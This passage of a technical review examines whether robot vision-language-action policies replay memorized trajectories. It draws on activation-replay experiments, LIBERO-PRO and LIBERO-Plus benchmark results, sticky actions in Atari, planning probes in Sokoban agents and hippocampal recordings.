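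Success rates also don't measure changes in how the robot moves. Jin and colleagues amplified features in layer 5 of the action expert by 50 percent and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Amplifying one feature from their rankings raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres, and amplifying a randomly chosen feature in another task raised it by 6.1 centimetres. The robot succeeded in every attempt. A feature can evidently have a specific, graded effect on movement without scoring high in any of the rankings.

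These two features were the clearest of the 12 Jin and colleagues tried. In a follow-up with new starting positions and different features, amplifying one raised the bowl by only 0.9 centimetres, and amplifying another lifted a milk carton no higher than amplifying a random feature did. When the instruction had nothing to do with manipulation, amplifying the bowl feature did not make the robot lift the bowl any higher. The features seem to adjust a movement the policy is already making, which is weaker evidence of a self-contained skill than if they started the movement.

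### Playing one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues looked for replay without sorting features. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction. At every timestep of the new task, they overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. Then they checked whether the arm's movements were closer to the recorded task or the new one.

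In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, π0.5 made the movements of the recorded task. It completed the task it had been given in only 2.6 percent. The arm moved to where the objects had been in the other scene, regardless of what was there now. Results for other policies varied:

| Policy | Success at the given task | Followed the recorded task | Same, with near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
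| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The third column leaves out cases in which the movement resembled both tasks about equally. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses a different measure, based on gripper velocity. The evidence for replay is strong for π0.5 and fairly strong for OpenVLA-OFT. In the other policies, the injected activations often disrupted the task without clearly producing the recorded task.

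Disruption alone does not explain the result for π0.5. When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same overall size, the movements were closer to the recorded task in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance. On a real arm, injecting recorded activations made the robot carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. With random activations, it did so in 1 of 48 attempts. The displaced-object trials described earlier used the same method.

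These experiments show that the late layers of the action expert hold a movement plan tied to positions in the workspace, and that π0.5 does not correct the plan when it does not match the scene. They are weaker evidence that the policy recalled those positions from memory. A policy that located the object by sight would also have to turn its location into movements, and replaying the activations from that stage would send the arm to the same place. In the real-arm trials, π0.5 did reach for the displaced object when nobody changed its activations.

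When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data, the injected recording took over just as often. This also suggests that the test does not measure how much the policy memorized, since a tenfold change in the data might have changed the result if it did. They expect the effect to weaken with more varied data, rather than with more demonstrations of the same tasks, but they have not tested this.

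Another experiment shuffled the timesteps of the recorded activations. In one test, the arm followed the recorded task in all 54 episodes with the original order and still did so in 87 percent with the shuffled order. In three other versions of the policy, it followed the task in about 71 percent of episodes with the shuffled order. If each moment's activations held only the next small movement, shuffling should have scrambled the trajectory, so part of the signal, such as where the arm is heading, probably stays the same throughout the recording. This somewhat supports the idea that sustained activity can carry a particular trajectory, although the test involved whole layers, not individual features.

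A constant signal can also represent a goal. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a fixed direction to layer 2 of PaliGemma, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler. π0.5 then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone, and 6 with the filler and a random direction. The added direction stayed the same throughout each episode, so it specified the task while the rest of the policy produced the movements. Since Grant and colleagues calculated and tested the direction in the same scenes, the experiment doesn't show whether such a signal would work in others.

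### Choosing actions by their features

If event-related features reflect real skill, favouring actions that activate them might improve a robot's performance. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested a version of this idea on Octo-Base, a larger version of the Octo-Small policy, in the SimplerEnv simulator. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people start optimizing it.

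Octo-Base's features varied with the task and its phase, and in a small pilot some were associated with success. The experiment computed a reward from feature activity. At each step the policy, without further training, proposed several short action sequences, and a selection program picked the one with the highest reward.

The program found sequences with much higher feature rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not complete more tasks. Octo-Base succeeded in all four test episodes when it ran normally and in three of four with the researchers' own procedure for sampling actions. It succeeded in one of four when the program selected sequences by feature reward, the same as when the program chose sequences at random or used random features. Four episodes are too few to show that the selection did harm, since two equally good methods would differ by three successes to one about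 half the time.

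## Behavioural tests for memorized trajectories

Behavioural tests for memorization change something that a memorized sequence of actions can't adjust to, then check whether the agent still succeeds. Researchers training game-playing agents developed these tests years before anyone applied them to VLAs.

### Fixed action sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets agents play Atari 2600 games. In its original version, almost every game was deterministic. It always started in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores everything it has tried as a tree, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally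 tries a random action to find a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions. At each timestep, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. A memorized sequence with 20 changes of action would run exactly as planned only 0.3 percent of the time (0.75²⁰). The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen how much each action is worth.

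| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN until sticky actions were added. Varying only the start of the game is a weaker test. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still perform well when each game opens with a random number of idle steps, because the rest of the game is still deterministic. Sticky actions soon became common practice, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default.

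Sticky actions expose an agent that doesn't react to what happens, but not one that has memorized the right reaction to every screen of a particular level.

### Levels the agent has never seen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which maze-solving agents often memorized specific mazes despite sticky actions and random starts. The paper's own solution is CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on new levels of the same kind.

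Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Agents with the basic network that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the levels they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. A deeper network did better on new levels at every training set size. The later Procgen benchmark applies the same design to 16 games, including CoinRun.

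The gap between training and test scores can be used as a graded measure of memorization, which suits a comparison with timing statistics better than a yes-or-no verdict. But a low score on new levels doesn't show why the agent did poorly. It may have repeated actions that worked elsewhere or failed to recognize an obstacle.

### LIBERO-PRO

The standard LIBERO test varies very little. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that in six of the ten tasks in one suite, the object to pick up is in the same place in all 50 starting states. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. All of these positions are within 5 millimetres of those in the training demonstrations, so a robot could pass by repeating a demonstration.

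LIBERO-PRO, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2025, changes one of five things at a time:

- **Objects:** their colour, texture or size.
- **Positions:** where the objects start.
- **Wording:** the phrasing of the instruction.
- **Task:** the goal itself, using objects and actions from training.
- **Environment:** the background, such as a different table.

These are the success rates on the LIBERO-Goal suite, where the policies normally score above 90 percent:

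| Policy | Objects | Positions | Wording | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 96% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 39% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 38% | 97% | 0% | 46% |

A policy that replays memorized movements can still score well when objects are restyled or instructions are reworded, because the movements from training still work. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy made the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and when they replaced the salad dressing it was supposed to pick up with a can of soup. A benchmark average can therefore be misleading. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA scores 52 percent overall on LIBERO-PRO but zero whenever the objects move or the task changes.

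The 38 percent for π0.5 is also an average of very different results. With the objects moved, the policy succeeded in 88 to 98 percent of attempts at three of the tasks and never succeeded at five others, so whether it seems to have memorized its training depends on the task.

The zeros for new tasks may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Singh and Kanjilal explain that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy could therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal. They couldn't establish which published results this affected. They cite a re-test, posted in an online discussion thread, in which π0.5's average success on new tasks rose from 4 to 26 percent once it received the right instruction. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) reports 26.0 percent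 for π0.5 and 21.1 percent for π0. The results for moved objects are more reliable, since π0 still succeeded in only 5.0 percent of those attempts.

### Higher scores in 2026

Several newer policies handle these changes much better. Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA receives an explicit list of object positions from a separate vision component. They trained it on about 130,000 demonstrations, generated from LIBERO's by moving and rotating the objects. Tang, Zhang and colleagues used no demonstrations in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). Their model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, learned by trial and error in simulation and reasons in words before each movement. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) also reports large gains, but PatchWAM, the policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), still fails nearly every time. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO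 suites.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Moved objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 2025 results | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, 2025 results | 97% | 21% | 1% |
| π0.5, 2026 re-test | – | 27% | 26% |
| PatchWAM | 98% | 9% | 5% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | – | 42% | 48% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 74% | 58% | 57% |

The model with the lowest standard score does best on new tasks and about as well as RageVLA on moved objects, so the standard score is evidently a poor indicator of how much a policy has memorized.

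Scores are higher still on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. It varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. The policy in *E0.5* (2026) succeeded in 88.8 percent of the tasks after training only on the original LIBERO tasks. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0 percent for another policy without extra training. *Leap-VLA* (2026) lists 69.6 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 61.6 percent for a version of π0.

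These figures are weaker evidence against replay than similar scores on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects would be. Different lighting or a noisier image leaves every object in place, so the old movements still work. Changing the robot's starting pose is a better test, because a fixed series of relative movements would end in the wrong place. E0.5 succeeded in 83.7 percent of cases with a changed starting pose and 98.5 percent of cases with altered lighting.

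A low LIBERO-Plus score can also result from technical text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", which the benchmark adds to the instructions for most of the altered tasks. When Ide and colleagues removed this text, one version of SmolVLA improved from 7.3 to 59.0 percent on one suite, but eight of the ten policies they tested changed by at most 8.2 points.

### Replay or poor perception

A policy can also fail in a changed situation because its visual input is degraded. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 disturbances, including blurred images, misleading instructions and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5 percent of its normal success rate, even though the objects were in their usual places. A replay that ignored the images would have worked as well as before,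 so the policy must have been using them, perhaps to locate the object or to select a memorized movement.

The same benchmark includes a test similar to sticky actions, in which some of the robot's commands are lost. The seven policies kept 70 percent of their normal success on average, which suggests that they usually correct for movements that did not happen.

Moving an object by increasing distances gives more detail than a single test. Singh and Kanjilal did this with ten LIBERO tasks, shifting the object along one axis of the table:

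| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0.0% | 44.5% |

A fixed path would miss an object that had moved 14 centimetres, so π0.5 must often adjust its movements, though within limits. When the object had moved 35 centimetres, it was out of the arm's reach in half of the attempts. RageVLA succeeded in 83 percent of the remaining attempts and π0.5 in none.

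Success rates alone can't distinguish replay from other failures, but changing what the policy perceives can help. Singh and Kanjilal gave RageVLA a list of object positions with the entries swapped, but left the real objects and camera images unchanged. Success in the original LIBERO layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. Replaying memorized movements would have worked best in those layouts, so RageVLA was evidently using the positions it received. The test requires a policy with a separate input for object positions, which most VLAs don't have.

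The robot's success also depends on how often it takes in new images. By default, π0.5 carries out all 50 movements of its plan before it does so, which takes 2.5 seconds in LIBERO. Ide and colleagues moved objects by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where another policy, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75 percent of the time, as evidence that the task was possible there. π0.5 succeeded in 40.2 percent of attempts at these positions by default and in 89.5 percent when it took in new images after every ten movements.

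This makes it harder to predict behaviour from timing. The network is the same under both settings, so its features would have identical onset counts and run lengths on a fixed set of training recordings. But the policy handles moved objects twice as well under one setting as under the other.

### A policy that works like a lookup table

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, looked for replay in the movements themselves. A diffusion policy generates its movements from random noise, as π0.5's action expert does. He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then compared each new sequence of movements with the two most similar ones from training:

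S = 1 − (distance to the nearest training sequence) / (distance between the two training sequences)

A score of 1 means an exact copy of a training sequence, and 0.5 means a sequence halfway between two of them. The score doesn't measure whether the movement was correct. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. It also produced a training sequence when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

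If the policy only retrieves stored movements, a simpler program should be able to do the same job. He et al. built one called the Action Lookup Table, which converts the current camera images into a short list of numbers, finds the most similar moment in the demonstrations, and plays back the movements that followed. They also tried a search that compares images pixel by pixel.

| Method | Successful grasps, familiar positions | Time per decision |
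|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s |
| Action Lookup Table | 100% | 0.009 s |
| Pixel-by-pixel search | 63.3% | 0.09 s |

The lookup table takes up 45.5 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. In seven scenes with distracting changes but the cup in a familiar place, the diffusion policy chose the right training sequence five times. The lookup table also chose correctly five times, and it flagged the other two scenes as unfamiliar.

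He and colleagues argue that memorizing is useful when demonstrations are scarce. Thirty or even 200 examples are too few to learn to blend movements reliably, whereas a person has already carried out each stored movement successfully. The robot can still react to changes because it keeps taking new images and choosing again. The evidence comes from one task with very little data, and He and colleagues expect diffusion policies may begin to generalize with much larger datasets.

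Memorized content need not produce sustained activity. Each entry in the lookup table stands for one moment of one demonstration, so in a network that worked this way, a feature for a single entry would fire only briefly.

### Comparing timing with behaviour

The most direct check would be to measure timing and robustness in the same policies. A rough version is possible by combining the moved-object results of Ide and colleagues with the average run lengths in *Beyond Task Success*, which cover four of the same policies:

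| Policy | Relative run length | Success with moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.120 | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 0.203 | 22.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.367 | At least 75% |
| π0 | 0.584 | 12.9% |

Without VLA-JEPA, longer runs go with less success, as the heuristic predicts, but three policies would fall in that order by chance one time in six. VLA-JEPA breaks the pattern, although its score is inflated because Ide and colleagues chose the positions where it did well. The long runs of π0 may also come from its failed attempts, about a third of the total, since features tend to stay on while a robot is stuck. Ranking the policies by the share of their visual features that are memorized gives a different order, with π0 close to π0.5 and X-VLA far above both.

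Comparing versions of a single policy would avoid most of these problems. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual tasks, in 21 combinations of task and training method. Every combination made the policy worse at handling moved objects. In one task, its success with moved objects fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent, while its score on the standard test stayed at 100 percent. Running the same recordings through the versions before and after this training would show whether feature timing changes when a policy loses generality, and whether larger losses go with larger timing changes.

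## Activity inside agents trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike most of the robot policies above, which see only the current frame, many agents trained by reinforcement learning have recurrent networks, whose activity also depends on their own activity one timestep earlier. In its simplest form, a recurrent network follows the rule

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + V xₜ)

Here h is the network's activity, x is the input, W and V are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A unit that feeds back onto itself with a weight of 1 and receives no other input keeps its value indefinitely. With a weight of 0.9, its value falls to about a third after ten timesteps. Sustained firing in such a network can therefore hold information about something the agent no longer sees.

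Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained two agents on the same task. One had an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards), and the other had no memory. Two flashes appeared on a screen, between 167 and 1,667 milliseconds apart. After the second flash, the agent had to wait for the same length of time before shifting its gaze to a target.

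In the LSTM, overall activity rose steadily between the flashes and then fell, returning to its starting level when it was time to respond. This agent was nearly perfect, even at intervals it had not trained on. The agent without memory also learned the task, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path and used its position on the path as a clock, and it did worse at new intervals. So the agent with long-lasting internal activity had the more general solution.

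Deverett and colleagues also froze an LSTM at its random initial weights and trained only the rest of the agent. The agent learned the task equally well, so long-lasting activity can evidently be useful even when the recurrent network that produces it is untrained.

### Slow and fast layers in a virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, measured how quickly activity changes and how much of it is shared across tasks. They trained a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom (separate ways of moving) on four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The agent was not told which task it was doing and had to work that out from its camera.

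The agent's network had two recurrent parts. A core LSTM learned to predict future reward, and a policy module of one to three LSTM layers turned the core's output and the sensory input into movements. Merel and colleagues recorded every LSTM unit during 25 trials of each task. Activity typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds in core units and over less than a second in policy units. The core's activity differed sharply between tasks, while the policy module's activity overlapped more, especially during behaviours that several tasks require, such as running.

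The slower activity was specific to a task and the faster activity was shared, but this doesn't clearly support the timing heuristic because activity specific to one task isn't necessarily memorized. A signal for "this is a maze" could be useful in any maze, and the comparison was between different tasks, not between familiar and unfamiliar layouts of the same task.

The two parts also had different training objectives, which could explain much of the difference in the speed of their activity, since expected reward changes more slowly than leg movements. The rat's movements, like its network's activity, had fast components (5 to 25 cycles per second) that were similar across tasks and slower components that differed more. Any network that tracked these movements would tend to show the same pattern, whether or not it had memorized anything.

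Between the two taps, units in both the core and the policy module became active one after another, together covering the whole interval. The order was much the same each time the rat performed the routine. Units in the policy module also fired in similar sequences during running, and those sequences were largely the same across tasks. A short burst at a consistent moment could therefore belong to a movement the agent used in several tasks or to a routine it used in only one.

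Merel and colleagues tested what each part contributed by holding selected units at their average activity during the tapping task. When they held 64 units in the last policy layer constant, the rat could no longer perform the spinning jump it normally used to reach the orb. When they held core units constant, it could still jump but sometimes missed. Replaying the policy activity from a natural spin sometimes made the rat spin again, but replaying core activity rarely did. The slower core seems to direct movements that the faster layers carry out, much as an active option governs the actions within a skill. These tests covered only two trained agents, and some of the results are individual examples.

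### Steady units that hold a past episode

In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger, 2021), the steadiest units hold memories of particular episodes, but those memories help the agent adapt. The agent uses meta-learning, which means it learns how to learn new tasks quickly. In each episode it sees the same two objects six times, and only one gives a reward. The agent has to guess the first time and can then choose the right object.

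Some pairs of objects return in later episodes. At the end of each episode, the agent stores the state of its 256-unit LSTM along with a code that identifies the pair. When the pair returns, a learned gate for each unit controls how much of that unit's stored value is restored. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained 50 agents, analysed the best 30, and tested them on objects that had not appeared in training. When a pair returned, the agents usually chose correctly on the first try.

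About a quarter of the units had almost fully open gates, and about 30 percent had almost closed gates. The open-gated units, which AlKhamissi and colleagues call episodic, changed less within an episode. Silencing them lowered first-try performance on returning pairs by about 30 percent but had little effect on how quickly the agent found the cross that starts each trial. Silencing the other units, which they call abstract, made the agent slower to find the cross and also lowered first-try performance, though more gradually.

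For the episodic units, each stored state comes from one earlier episode, but the agent formed these memories after training, about new objects, and needed a general procedure to store and use them. The memorized features in the robot studies supposedly reflect episodes from training. The episodic units therefore don't confirm that steady activity means memorization of training episodes.

Episode coverage would not identify these units either. Unlike the hypothetical kitchen feature, an episodic unit can be active in every episode and hold a different value in each, so only its value is specific to the episode. Neither onset count nor relative run length records that value. The silencing experiment also sorted units by their gates, not their timing, and the link between open gates and steadiness is an average over groups of units.

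### Past and future positions in a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that had to remember much more about their surroundings. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in each episode. The agent sees only the nearest 9 by 11 squares and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. When food runs out in one place, the agent has to look elsewhere and come back later.

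The agents had a recurrent network of 512 units. After exploring a new arena, they returned to food sites by direct routes and preferred sites where they had met fewer predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made them much worse at the task.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the network's state at each timestep and fitted a linear formula to predict where the agent had been or would be, relative to its starting point. The predictions beat chance for positions up to 50 to 100 timesteps in the past or future, which is similar to the roughly 95 timesteps the agents typically went between bites of food. A single formula worked across many arenas, so the network did not need a separate code for each layout, although every arena had the same size and orientation.

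Information can last for 100 timesteps even if no single unit stays on that long, because a linear formula combines all 512 units and different units can carry the same information at different moments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that partly separate groups of units carried information about past and future positions, and that these groups were more separate at longer time spans.

The result depended heavily on the training objective. The agents were trained to report their current position as well as to seek reward. Without this extra objective, the formula predicted positions no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Changing what a network has to report can therefore change the information in its activity, even if the environment and the reward stay the same.

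### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Two studies examined Sokoban agents with a recurrent network called DRC, which repeats its internal computation three times before each move. Its three layers each have 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one value per square.

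In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of an agent that pushes boxes around a board. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both worked much better than probes that saw only the board, including on levels the agent had not trained on. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved during the wait, which suggests that the agent was still working on its plan.

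They then changed the agent's plans by adding the probes' directions to the network's activity. In levels with a short and a long route, they marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route after this change and after adding random directions of similar size.

| What changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
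|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore influence what the agent does. Each plan is specific to one level, because the path to a target depends on where the walls are. But the agent builds these plans during the episode for levels it has never seen, so a general skill can produce activity that is tied to a single layout.

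In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels hold these plans. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a square is active if the plan is to push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is done, and then a short-term channel holds it. Four more agents, trained from different random starts, also developed both kinds of channel.

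How long a square stays active depends on how far ahead the agent plans the move. If the agent plans two pushes at step 5 of a 60-step episode, one for step 15 and one for step 45, their squares stay active for 10 and 40 steps, or 17 and 67 percent of the episode, even though both pushes belong to the same plan. Averaging a channel over the whole board, as Swann and colleagues averaged over image patches, would lengthen the activity further, because the channel would stay active as long as any push of the kind it represents remained to be made.

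To check whether the channels carry information forward in time, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' previous values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing a random 37 of those lowered it by 41.3 percent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Unlike onset counts and run lengths, this test can separate stored information from activity that the current input would produce anyway.

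On large boards, the agent sometimes failed because its activity did not last long enough. After training on boards of 10 by 10 squares, it could solve one winding level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40, where the plan faded before it connected the box to the target. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that maintain the plan, the activity lasted longer and the agent solved the level at 40 by 40. Here more sustained activity made the agent generalize better, the opposite of what we would expect from the timing heuristic. However, strengthening the weights too much could leave the agent stuck on a wrong path.

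### How training and task shape the time course

A network can hold the same information with steady activity or with a series of short bursts. In *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory* (2019), Orhan and Ma trained recurrent networks on several tasks that required remembering something over a delay. Some networks kept nearly the same units active throughout the delay, while in others, units became active one after another. The networks ranged continuously between these extremes, depending on the task and the network's properties.

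*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes two mechanisms that can make a network's units become active one after another. The network's activity can drift slowly through a series of states, or it can follow a repeating cycle, only part of which is used for the task. In mathematical models and more than 35,000 trained networks, which mechanism appeared was linked to the length of the delay and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. With longer delays, the networks could not learn the task at all if the learning rate was above a certain limit.

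The training method also affects internal activity. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 units to judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated and ignore the other. One group learned from rewards and the other from the correct answers (supervised learning). Training stopped when a network reached 95 percent accuracy, so the two groups performed about equally well.

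Kononov and colleagues then kept the signal on longer than usual and waited for each network's activity to settle. Networks trained on correct answers nearly always reached a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same as long as the input does. Networks trained on rewards often kept oscillating, especially when the signal was ambiguous. Starting from a wider range of random weights made oscillation much more common in the reward-trained networks but hardly affected the others.

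This difference could change how a classifier labels the units. Suppose a unit is active in every episode, with a peak just above the onset threshold. If it stays on throughout, the LIBERO formula of Swann and colleagues gives it a score of 0.31, and it is labeled memorized. If it oscillates, switching on four times for an eighth of the episode each time, it scores 0.99 and is labeled general. Two networks that perform the same task with the same accuracy could therefore seem to differ in memorization because one learned from rewards and the other from correct answers.

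Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but they have not tested this by suppressing the oscillations. They compared only one reinforcement-learning algorithm with one supervised method, on closely related tasks. They also analysed extended trials, and the oscillations may be less visible in trials of normal length.

The clearest example of sustained activity as a reusable component comes from networks trained by supervised learning. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on up to 15 tasks. In one task, the network received a direction, stored it during a delay, and then responded in that direction, while in another it responded in the opposite direction. The networks stored directions using a ring of fixed points, each representing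 one direction. The activity moved to the matching point and stayed there until the delay ended.

Different tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call such shared patterns dynamical motifs. Other motifs handled operations such as sorting stimuli into categories. Much larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs, so limited capacity does not explain the sharing. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, each motif depended on particular clusters of units, and removing a cluster impaired only the tasks that needed its motif. After initial training, the networks could learn new tasks quickly by recombining existing motifs.

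The length of the delay determines how long the activity on the ring lasts. If a trial has two seconds of other events and a one-second delay, the remembered direction stays on the ring for a third of the trial. A four-second delay raises that to two-thirds, even though the weights, the ring and everything the network has memorized are the same in both trials.

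## Brain recordings of events, held information and practised movements

Neuroscientists compared brief and sustained brain activity decades before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy. They have also changed animals' tasks, blocked inputs to brain areas and destroyed tissue, so their results often show whether a cell's response carries over to a new situation. Nerve cells fire electrical pulses called spikes, and a burst is several spikes in quick succession.

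### Cells that distinguish laps and scene changes

The best evidence linking event-tied activity with reusable units comes from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Many of its cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (2021) reviews an experiment in which mice ran around a square track and got food once every four laps. The laps were otherwise identical. The researchers recorded 3,506 cells in 14 mice. About 72 percent were place cells, and about 30 percent fired more strongly on one particular lap than on the other three.

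The mice had to learn this distinction. In five of them, the share of cells with a preferred lap rose from 17 percent on the first day to 29 percent after eight days of training. The preference also depended on the laps having an order. When mice got food after every lap, the share fell from 28 to 9 percent.

Changing the task separated the preferred lap from the preferred place:

| Change | Where the cells fired | Which lap they preferred |
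|---|---|---|
| Circular track instead of a square one | Changed | Similar in 38% of cells |
| A fifth lap before the food | Stayed the same | Many cells for laps 3 and 4 moved to laps 4 and 5 |
| Blocked input from the medial entorhinal cortex | Stayed the same | Changed |

The cells also kept their lap preferences when the researchers doubled the length of randomly chosen laps, so those preferences did not just reflect how far the mouse had run since the food.

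The 38 percent for the circular track is the share of cells whose activity across the four laps correlated above 0.6 between the two tracks. Two unrelated sets of four random numbers reach that level about 20 percent of the time. For three of the four laps, the cells did clearly better than chance, so some of the lap code carries over, but in fewer than 38 percent of cells.

A lap is also a long event, since the mice took about 98 seconds to run four of them. A signal that stayed on for one whole lap would last about 25 seconds and have a relative run length of 0.25. A typical lap cell instead fires at its preferred spot on every lap, and is more active there on its preferred lap. It would therefore have about four onsets in four laps, the same as a place cell with no preferred lap. The relative strength of the bursts transfers to the new track, but neither onset count nor relative run length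 reflects it. The place where the cell fires does not transfer, so the same burst contains one reusable signal and one that is specific to the track.

Human brains have cells that respond briefly when one event ends and another begins. Researchers recorded 580 cells in and around the hippocampus of people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The participants watched 90 short film clips. After a cut, 42 cells fired within about 0.3 seconds, whether the cut led to a new scene in the same film or to a different film. Another 36 responded only to cuts to a different film. Neither group responded when a clip started or ended, so a sudden change in the image does not explain the responses.

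Every clip was new to the participants, so these cells could not have been replaying a memory of the cuts. Their activity is a good example of general bursts, but it also predicted how well people later remembered the clips. A cell can therefore respond in the same way to every new event and still help the brain store a particular one.

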